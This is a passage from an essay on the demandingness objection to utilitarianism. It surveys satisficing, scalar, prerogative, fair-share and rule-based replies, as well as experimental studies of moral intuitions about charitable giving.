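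Setting the threshold as a share of the best possible result doesn't help. If one button saves ten people, another saves nine of them, and the threshold is 90%, a person is allowed to press the second button and leave the tenth to die.

Chappell's version avoids these results by limiting how much a person must sacrifice. As Nilekani describes it, an act is permissible if its consequences are at least as good as those of anything else the person could do without sacrificing more than some fixed amount. Pressing either button requires no sacrifice, so the person has to save all ten. Bradley had argued that earlier attempts to build personal sacrifice into the theory failed. Rogers's *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (2010) claims that a version of satisficing can meet Bradley's objections.

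Someone still has to choose the fixed amount. On the logarithmic formula, the person on $60,000 must give a tenth if the limit is 0.03 points a year, and half if it is 0.21. Chappell tries to justify the amount with a theory of when people deserve blame.

The philosopher Spencer Case raises a different doubt, which Nilekani also discusses. Even if satisficing permits people to give only a tenth, they have most reason to give nearly everything, because that does the most good. This won't satisfy a critic who thinks people have good reasons, and not just permission, to go on with their own lives.

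### Better and worse without a requirement

Norcross goes further and drops the idea of obligation. In his scalar utilitarianism, acts are only better or worse than one another. Giving 10% is better than giving 1%, which is better than giving nothing, but no point on the scale separates wrong acts from right ones.

The main argument for this view is that nothing in the consequences corresponds to such a point. Each extra 1% of the person's $60,000 adds about 10.6 points to other people's lives. A theory that forbids giving 9% and permits giving 10% treats the tenth 1% as far more important than the eleventh, although both do the same good. Anyone who thinks that only well-being matters will find this argument hard to answer.

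Critics say that the scalar view gives up too much by denying that any act is wrong. It implies that a murderer, or someone who lets a child drown to keep their shoes dry, has not acted wrongly, only much worse than they could have. A scalar utilitarian can reply that nothing that matters is lost by calling these acts much worse than the alternatives instead of wrong, and that societies have good reason to punish murderers whether or not philosophers call murder wrong.

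Tanyi's *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory* describes the scalar view as making no demands on people but still giving them reasons to act. Those reasons are as weighty as the demands they replace. Under the scalar view, giving more would still be better until, by the earlier calculation, the giver is living on $17 a year.

The philosopher Martin Peterson treats right and wrong as matters of degree. On his theory, giving away nearly everything is partly right because it helps strangers, and partly wrong because of what it does to the giver and their family. Tanyi objects that people deciding what to do will presumably choose whichever act is most right, which may still be giving away nearly everything.

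### Wrong acts and blame

Other utilitarians keep the demand but deny that people deserve blame for falling short of it. They can draw on chapter 5 of *Utilitarianism*, where Mill wrote that people call an act wrong only when they think the person who did it ought to be punished, whether by law, other people's opinion or their own conscience. Punishment and blame are also acts, so a utilitarian will judge them by their consequences.

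Suppose a hundred people each live on $60,000. If public opinion condemns anybody who gives less than half, ten people give $30,000 each, and the other ninety ignore it and give nothing. That raises $300,000. If public opinion condemns only those who give less than a tenth, sixty people give $6,000 each, which raises $360,000. These numbers are invented, but if people respond in roughly this way, utilitarians should blame only those who give less than a tenth. On Mill's definition of wrongness, giving a tenth is then not wrong, although giving half would do more good.

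Mulgan objects that blaming someone is different from judging that they deserve blame. It may be useful to blame an innocent person as an example to others, but that doesn't make the person blameworthy. Likewise, condemning people who give little would discourage them, but they may still deserve it.

Parfit argued that some people who act wrongly are blameless. In one of his examples, Clare can give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one. She loves her child, so she helps the child. Clare acts wrongly by the utilitarian criterion, but her motives are among the best a person could have, because parents who loved their children less would do less good overall.

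Mulgan tests Parfit's excuse on a character called Affluent, who already gives a lot to charity. She has enough money left for either her children's music lessons or another donation, and she chooses the lessons. Her motives don't seem to be among the best available. If she had been more impartial, she would have donated regularly, and the good done would have far outweighed the loss to her family. She also can't say the choice surprised her, because she has known for years that such appeals would keep coming. Parfit's excuse may cover a parent who can't bring themselves to neglect a child, but not someone who regularly spends spare money on their family.

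### Extra weight for one's own interests

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler changes the theory itself by allowing each person to count their own interests for more than other people's, up to some limit. If the limit is ten, a person may refuse to do the best act as long as other people lose no more than ten times what the person would have lost by doing it. The extra weight is optional, so anyone may still do the best act. If it were compulsory, generous people would be acting wrongly.

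Rescues that require little sacrifice remain compulsory. A drowning child stands to lose 120 points, so a passer-by who gives their own well-being ten times the weight of the child's must wade in unless they would lose more than 12 points. Someone earning $60,000 would lose about 0.0025 points by ruining a $500 suit. Even a broken leg that lowered their life satisfaction by two points for six months would be a loss of only one point.

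The prerogative makes a difference when the sacrifice is very large. Someone with 40 years left at a life satisfaction of 8 would lose 240 points by dying. Maximising utilitarianism requires them to die if that would save three children, because the children would gain 360 points in total. If the prerogative lets them give their own well-being ten times the weight, they may refuse unless their death would save more than twenty children.

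For money, a weight of ten changes almost nothing. With no extra weight, the person may stop giving only when they live on about $17 a year, and the weight multiplies that figure:

| Weight on own interests | Yearly spending at which giving may stop | Share of $60,000 given away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17 | nearly all |
| 10 | $170 | nearly all |
| 100 | $1,700 | 97% |
| 1,000 | $17,000 | 72% |
| 3,170 | $54,000 | 10% |

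The formula may miss some of the person's losses, such as giving up a hobby or moving away from friends. Suppose giving half lowered the person's well-being by 2 points a year, about ten times the formula's figure. Multiplied by ten, that loss is 20 points, compared with 528 points for the people who would gain.

A weight large enough to permit an ordinary comfortable life can also permit killing for money. The philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out in 1984 that Scheffler's prerogative would let people cause harm for their own benefit, as well as allow it to happen. Suppose a man's uncle has 30 years left at a life satisfaction of 6, worth 120 points, and his death would cause 7 points of grief. With a weight of 3,170, the nephew on $60,000 may secretly kill him for an inheritance of about $8,600. A weight of ten would forbid that killing but permit it for a large enough inheritance. If the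 inheritance would raise the nephew's spending to $240,000 a year for 40 years, he would gain about 17 points, which count as 166 and outweigh the 127 points lost.

Scheffler later offered practical reasons why morality should let people allow harm, but not cause it, for the sake of their own projects. Nilekani reports that Mulgan answered with a dilemma. If the reasons are good enough to rule out causing any such harm, they also seem to rule out harming one person to prevent greater harm to others, a general ban that Scheffler didn't want. If they aren't good enough, some killings for profit remain permissible. A theorist who accepts the general ban avoids the problem in the uncle's case but has moved a long way from utilitarianism.

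Kagan also asked what justifies the prerogative. The fact that people care more about their own projects than about strangers doesn't show that they are right to.

### A fair share

The philosopher Liam Murphy thinks critics have misdescribed the problem. In his view, people resent having to do more because others do less. His principle therefore limits each person's sacrifice to the amount that would be best if everyone did their part.

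*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of the size of a fair share. It uses household surveys from 23 countries, which contain half of the world's poor, to estimate that cutting the poverty rate there from 12% to 1% would cost $170 billion a year. This is 5.5 times the amount by which poor people's incomes would have to rise, because real programmes can't tell exactly who is poor and by how much. Doing the same worldwide would cost about 0.3% of global output, which Stanford's business school puts at roughly $318 billion a year.

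If everyone paid 0.3% of their income, the person on $60,000 would owe $180 a year. Spent on nets, that would save one life about every 31 years. Utilitarians would want to end more than extreme poverty, so the true share is larger, but even ten times as much would be only 3% of the person's income. This reduces what the theory asks by far more than the earlier replies do, and it comes with a principled reason for stopping.

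The reason seems much weaker in a rescue case. Two children are drowning in a pond and two adults are standing nearby. Each adult could save one child by ruining a $100 pair of shoes, but one walks away. The other saves a child and could save the second by also ruining a $100 coat. Murphy's principle lets the rescuer leave without saving the second child, because each adult would have lost only a pair of shoes if both had helped. The principle limits the cost and not the number of rescues, so it would still require the second rescue if that cost nothing extra.

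Nearly everyone thinks the rescuer should go back in. It is unfair that the rescuer has to ruin a coat because the other adult was selfish, and the rescuer can reasonably demand payment from them. But the second child did nothing unfair and would lose 120 points. A defender of Murphy could say that leaving isn't wrong but shows a callous character. That is hard to accept, because the most obvious reason to call it callous is that the child needed help the rescuer could easily have given.

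The pond case also casts doubt on the $180 limit. Most people do not pay their share of the cost of ending poverty, so a donor who stops at $180 leaves people to die when others have failed to save them.

### Hooker's rule on aid

Rule utilitarians judge acts by the best general code, and in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) Hooker worked out what that code would require people to give. His rule requires people to help those in greater need even if their sacrifices add up to a significant loss over time. The rule is based on a person's total sacrifice over their life. If it considered each gift separately, people could never stop giving, because the next $6 for a net is always a small sacrifice.

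Hooker argues for a limit on what the code asks because the burden of teaching people to give up almost everything for strangers would be very heavy. If nine people in ten accepted a more modest rule, it would still raise far more money than charities receive now.

Mulgan has objected that such theories make a person's duty depend on the wrong facts. In an example Nilekani quotes, a well-off woman would owe 0.2% of her income if a million people were starving, and all of it if 2.5 billion were. Nilekani replies that it seems reasonable for duties to grow with need, and that better institutions might keep the cost from growing in proportion. The objection is strongest against a rule that simply divides the total cost of aid among everyone who can pay, which Hooker's rule does not do. His rule also gives the right answer in the pond case, because a rescuer who has lost a pair of shoes has come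 nowhere near making a significant sacrifice.

The rule's weakness is that "significant" is vague. If it means a loss of one point of well-being over a 40-year career, the logarithmic formula implies that the person on $60,000 should give about 8% a year. If it means ten points, they should give about 57%. Hooker accepts some vagueness, since people have to use judgement in applying any rule they can learn.

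A limit on the total would also allow someone who has given generously for 40 years to walk past a drowning child on the grounds that they have already done enough. Hooker could answer that the best code would contain a separate rule for emergencies close at hand, which are rare and usually easy to deal with, so the rule would require little sacrifice. Children with malaria are in just as much danger, but there are so many of them that a rule requiring people to save each one they could would bring back the original demand.

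## Replies that defend what the theory asks

Some utilitarians think the theory needs no change. They hold that someone who earns $60,000 a year and gives away only a tenth acts wrongly. In their view, the feeling that the theory asks too much is either confused or no evidence against it.

### Joe and Sally

In *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007), David Sobel imagines that Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one, while Sally will die unless she gets one of his. Utilitarianism requires Joe to give her a kidney. Critics say he would lose so much that he is morally permitted to refuse.

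Suppose losing a kidney would lower Joe's life satisfaction by half a point for 40 years, and Sally would otherwise live for 30 more years at 6. With a neutral point of 2, the losses are:

| Rule | Joe loses | Sally loses |
|---|---|---|
| Joe must give a kidney | 20 | 0 |
| Joe may refuse, and does | 0 | 120 |

If we judge how demanding a morality is by how much someone loses under it, the second rule is the more demanding one. Yet nobody raises the demandingness objection on Sally's behalf. Sobel infers that critics already assume that a loss a morality requires someone to bear matters more than a larger loss it allows someone else to suffer. Utilitarians deny this, so critics first have to show that utilitarians are wrong about it, and once they have, the complaint about demandingness adds nothing. Sobel concludes that people should reject consequentialism for some other reason or not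 at all.

Similarly, a person who gives away half of a $60,000 income loses far less well-being than others would lose if that person kept the money. People who call satisficing or Scheffler's prerogative "less demanding" are counting only the giver's loss.

Sobel argues against the usual explanation of why utilitarianism is wrong, that it must be false because the sacrifice it asks for is so large. This does not answer a simpler objection. A critic can say that someone who gives a tenth does nothing wrong, without claiming to know why. To the extent that people trust that judgement, it counts against utilitarianism.

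### Attempts to rescue the objection

Critics might answer that a "demand" is by definition something a theory requires, so Sally has no demand to complain about. Sobel replies that this only settles how the word is used. Someone who defines demands so narrowly still has to show why they matter more than the death of a person nobody helps. Others might object that utilitarianism never lets up and that people need occasional breaks from morality, but someone dying of kidney failure gets no break from the illness either.

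A third suggestion is that people can complain only about burdens they have to impose on themselves. Sobel tests this in a later chapter, *Understanding the Demandingness Objection* (2020), with a morality that never requires Joe to give a kidney but requires other people to take it by force. By this standard the new morality is less demanding, but it is plainly no better.

Sobel thinks the best answer comes from the philosopher Fiona Woollard, who holds that morality should generally require only what people can reasonably be expected to choose. This would explain why Joe's loss has special importance, since he has to make the choice and a large enough loss gives him good reason to choose otherwise.

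Sobel replies first that Woollard's principle helps Joe only if people have much stronger reasons to protect themselves than to help others. Someone who thinks saving Sally's life is an overwhelming reason will find it reasonable to expect Joe to give up the kidney. Second, suppose Sally could steal it. She would lose 120 points by leaving Joe alone, six times what he would lose by giving it, and she would be the one choosing. If large losses to the chooser cancel moral requirements, Sally may steal the kidney. Critics who reject that conclusion have to say that the reason against taking a kidney is far stronger than the reason to give one, which brings back the distinction between doing harm and allowing it that utilitarians reject.

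Woollard's *Dimensions of Demandingness* (2016) examines three sets of cases in which people seem to give some costs extra weight. She concludes that each set can be explained, but that each explanation requires a separate dimension of the demandingness objection.

Brian McElwee, in *Demandingness objections in ethics*, also defends the objection, but applies it only to a theory's account of what people are required to do. On this view, the objection doesn't apply to a utilitarian who says that giving nearly everything is best, as long as they don't say it is obligatory. In McElwee's purest version of the objection, an act can be non-obligatory even when the reasons for it outweigh all the reasons against it, because it requires too great a sacrifice from the person.

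York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, replies with the example of a village whose people agree to take turns keeping watch at night. If attackers come, the guard must blow a horn, which wakes the others but draws the attackers towards the guard. Most people would agree that a guard who sees attackers has to blow the horn, even at the risk of death. So there is no fixed limit on the sacrifice morality can require. York thinks the demandingness objection works only when a theory gives too weak a reason for the sacrifice, as when it requires people to give up their eyes to a stranger who would get more use out of them.

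York's version is reasonable, but the critic then has to explain why saving a life is too weak a reason to give up $5,500, and the size of the sacrifice can't be the whole explanation. None of these answers restores the demandingness objection as an independent argument. But a critic with separate grounds for thinking that people may favour themselves, or that doing harm is worse than allowing it, can still conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding.

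### What other moralities ask

Common-sense morality, like utilitarianism, sometimes requires people to give up their lives. It forbids Sally to take Joe's kidney even though she will die without it. *Care and demandingness*, an essay that questions demandingness objections in general, gives a similar example. A dying driver can reach the hospital in time only by running somebody over, and most people think the driver has to stop and die.

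Many people also think that citizens may have to give up their property or their lives in a war against a cruel regime. *The Demandingness Objection* argues that the stakes are as high today, because hundreds of millions of people live in extreme poverty, and that the rich would sacrifice less by giving money than soldiers do by giving their lives.

Rival theories can be just as demanding. *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory* points out that followers of Immanuel Kant who forbid all deception may have to let people die when a lie would save them. Virtue ethicists, who define right action as what an ideally virtuous person would do, seem to ask everyone to live like Gandhi.

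These comparisons show that a moral theory isn't refuted just because it demands a large sacrifice, but utilitarianism may still demand more than its rivals. Most people never want to steal a kidney, and a soldier's duty usually ends with the war, whereas someone who earns $60,000, lives on a tenth of it and donates the rest could save another life about every five weeks for as long as they earn.

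Defenders can reply that frequency doesn't matter. York imagines attackers coming every few nights and thinks the village guard would still have to blow the horn. But the guard agreed to the arrangement and is safer because of it, since others keep watch on the other nights. The donor has no such agreement with families in Guinea, which may be why the guard's duty is much easier to accept.

### Whether the feeling is reliable

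Sobel's charge that critics assume what they need to prove may itself rest on an assumption about how much moral intuitions count, as Tedesco (2011) points out in *Intuitions and the demands of consequentialism*. If the strong feeling that Joe may refuse is evidence in itself, critics are entitled to start from it. Tedesco still sides with the utilitarians, because he thinks research on how people form intuitions supports giving intuitions only a modest role.

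Some utilitarians argue that this feeling comes from self-interest. The philosophers who report it are mostly well off by world standards, and a morality that lets them keep their money suits them. Poorer people could share the bias if they hope to become rich, or if they grew up with stories in which the rich earned their position. Sobel raises these possibilities as a worry about one version of the objection. Braddock (2013), in *Defusing the demandingness objection*, argues more broadly that the causes of these intuitions are unreliable, and that people are not justified in holding them.

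A belief can benefit the person who holds it and still be true. Homeowners, for example, benefit from the true belief that burglary is wrong. It is also hard to find a neutral judge of how much people should give, because those who would give the money and the families who would receive it have opposite interests.

Utilitarians rely on intuitions too. Singer's argument for giving depends largely on the feeling that a passer-by must rescue a drowning child. Anyone who dismisses the demandingness intuition because of its origins has to examine the origins of this feeling as well. Braddock accepts that the same method casts doubt on other moral views that rest on considered judgements. The argument from bias is therefore a reason to trust the demandingness intuition less, particularly when one's own money is at stake, but not to ignore it.

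### Do people find the demands too high?

These replies matter less if few people have the intuition that the theory asks too much. Bruder and Tanyi (2014), in *Overdemanding Consequentialism?*, gave each of 143 students and staff at a German university one of four stories. In one, a new engineer can either build an orphanage in Africa that nobody else will build or take a job at home. Each participant read four versions of their story, which varied how well the job paid and how close it came to being a dream come true. They then said what they would do, what was "overall" the thing to do, and what morality demanded.

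As the utilitarian act required more sacrifice, more people rejected it. But even when it required the most, fewer than half on average said it was not the thing to do overall. Only about 28% rejected the act and also denied that morality demanded it. Bruder and Tanyi argue that only this group clearly supports the objection, since the others who rejected the act seem to accept the moral demand but think that other reasons can outweigh it.

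In a second experiment, 357 people divided €100 between themselves and a UNICEF vaccination programme, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. Some of them first listed three ways they could spend the money and did a short task that made them feel they had earned it. This group expected to keep about €67 on average, and thought it reasonable to keep slightly less than €60. Across the whole experiment, people thought morality allowed them to keep only about €26.

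In *Consequentialism and Its Demands*, Tanyi and Bruder (2014) surveyed 1,001 people who matched the German adult population in age, gender and schooling. One scenario was about whether to give a favourite €180 jacket to a freezing homeless person. In the most demanding versions, fewer than 55% rejected the utilitarian act, and fewer than 29% both rejected it and denied that morality demanded it. Because about 90% of people often agree in other research on moral intuitions, Tanyi and Bruder doubt that the demandingness intuition is widely shared.

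These results are a good reason for philosophers to stop assuming that everybody finds utilitarianism too demanding. They are weaker evidence about the demand that troubles the donor, to keep giving year after year, because each story asks for a single sacrifice. The story that comes closest, in which a person could give a large inheritance to charity or buy the house they have wanted since childhood, produced the most disagreement, with 63% of the university group rejecting the gift in its costliest version. In the UNICEF game, each person had a 1-in-357 chance that their choice would count, so giving away the whole €100 cost them about 28 cents on average. It is also hard to tell a real intuition from an opinion formed on the spot, and *Consequentialist Demands, Intuitions and Experimental Methodology* discusses this difficulty at length.

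The German survey also bears on the argument from self-interest. People with the least schooling rejected the utilitarian act slightly more often (45%) than everyone else (40%). If the intuition mainly protected the privileged, one would expect them to reject it less often. But schooling is only a rough guide to wealth, and nearly all Germans are rich compared with the people who receive nets.

### Helping strangers and harming for the greater good

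People may dislike utilitarianism because of what it asks them to give up, or because of what it permits them to do to others, as in the surgeon's case. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, designed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure the two attitudes separately. They wrote 94 statements and showed them to eleven philosophers, including Singer and some opponents of utilitarianism. They asked 960 people online to rate the 77 that remained, and used statistical analysis to group statements that tended to get similar ratings from the same person. The final scale has nine statements.

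Five of the nine statements measure what Kahane and colleagues call impartial beneficence, a concern for everyone's good even when it requires self-sacrifice. One is that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone whose kidneys have failed. Another is that failing to help someone is just as wrong as harming them, which Sobel's opponents deny. The other four measure instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people for the greater good, for example by torturing an innocent person to find a bomb.

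In a second sample of 282 people, support for impartial beneficence and support for instrumental harm were only weakly related. People with more empathy scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm, while people with mild psychopathic traits scored higher on instrumental harm. Agreement with an explicit statement of utilitarianism correlated at 0.37 with impartial beneficence and 0.16 with instrumental harm. Among moral philosophers, by contrast, the two attitudes were closely related. A reply to the demandingness objection is therefore unlikely to persuade ordinary people whose real worry is the surgeon case.

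About 40% of the second sample scored above the midpoint on impartial beneficence, so agreement with very demanding statements is not rare. But agreeing with such statements is easier than acting on them. Kahane and colleagues report that the median British donor gives £168 a year, about 0.6% of a median salary.

High scorers on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale aren't necessarily utilitarians either. Mihailov (2021) argues that Kantian ethics supports the same statements (*Measuring Impartial Beneficence*), which is further evidence that utilitarians aren't alone in asking a lot of people. Later researchers have adapted the scale to other languages, including French (*The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*) and German (*The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale*). *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* uses a Chinese version and finds that people who identify strongly with humanity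 make less moral distinction between those close to them and distant strangers.

In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett (2018) found that participants preferred a friend or spouse who was not impartial, but had no such preference about political leaders. This gives utilitarians who want to keep their friends another reason to be loyal to them.

### Accepting the demands

Some philosophers agree that morality requires almost everything of us. Case's *Rethinking Demandingness* quotes Kagan's remark that there is "simply no limit to the sacrifices" that consequentialism might require. The blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre quotes Singer as saying, "Maybe morality should be demanding."

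*Care and demandingness* gives a reason to expect no limit on how much morality can require. Drivers who suspect they took a wrong turn three hours ago can't treat the long drive back as evidence that the turn was right. Similarly, a child's life isn't worth less because many other children also need saving and saving them all would be expensive. The essay adds that someone who cares about the children may come to see giving as a large sacrifice worth making rather than an order from outside.

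The essay acknowledges that the comparison is weaker if morality is a set of rules that people agree to live by. Such rules resemble taxes, and a tax so high that hardly anyone pays it is a bad tax. But utilitarians usually think rightness doesn't depend on agreement.

Accepting the demand to maximise well-being has uncomfortable results even for heroes. Harriet Tubman escaped from slavery in Maryland and went back at least 13 times, at great risk, to free between 70 and 300 others. Sobel points out that she might have rescued a few more by going where the journey was easier instead of where her family lived. If so, maximising utilitarianism implies that some of her choices were wrong, and it would be outrageous to tell her that.

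Utilitarians can agree, because they judge blame by its effects. Condemning Tubman would discourage others and save nobody, so the right response is admiration. The same test applies to guilt. Suppose the donor gives $7,500 a year, and guilt would either raise this to $9,000 or make the donor stop giving. If the chance of stopping is more than one in six, the guilt does more harm than good.

*Care and demandingness* objects that an obligation may not be one in the ordinary sense if failing to meet it doesn't warrant the usual guilt or blame. That seems right. When these utilitarians call it wrong to give only a tenth, they mean little more than that giving more would be better, which is close to Norcross's scalar view. But this also makes their claim easier to believe, since most people probably object mainly to the thought that they deserve condemnation.

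The last worry is that utilitarianism defeats its own aim if nobody obeys it. People who hear the full demand may decide that morality is not for them and give nothing. This is a good reason not to preach the full demand to everybody, but it doesn't show that the theory is false. Utilitarians don't have to keep the theory secret either, because they can tell people that giving a tenth of their income is a good start and that giving more would be better.

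The essay also advises caution about extreme sacrifices, especially by people prone to guilt or acting on an argument that is new to them. Someone may be unable to regain a career or marriage they gave up for an idea that turns out to be mistaken.

A theory can also change what people do even if no one follows it fully. Many effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, have pledged at least a tenth of their income. Kahane and colleagues note that this arguably falls well short of the strict utilitarian ideal. But a tenth of the median British salary is about £2,700 a year, 16 times what the median donor gives.
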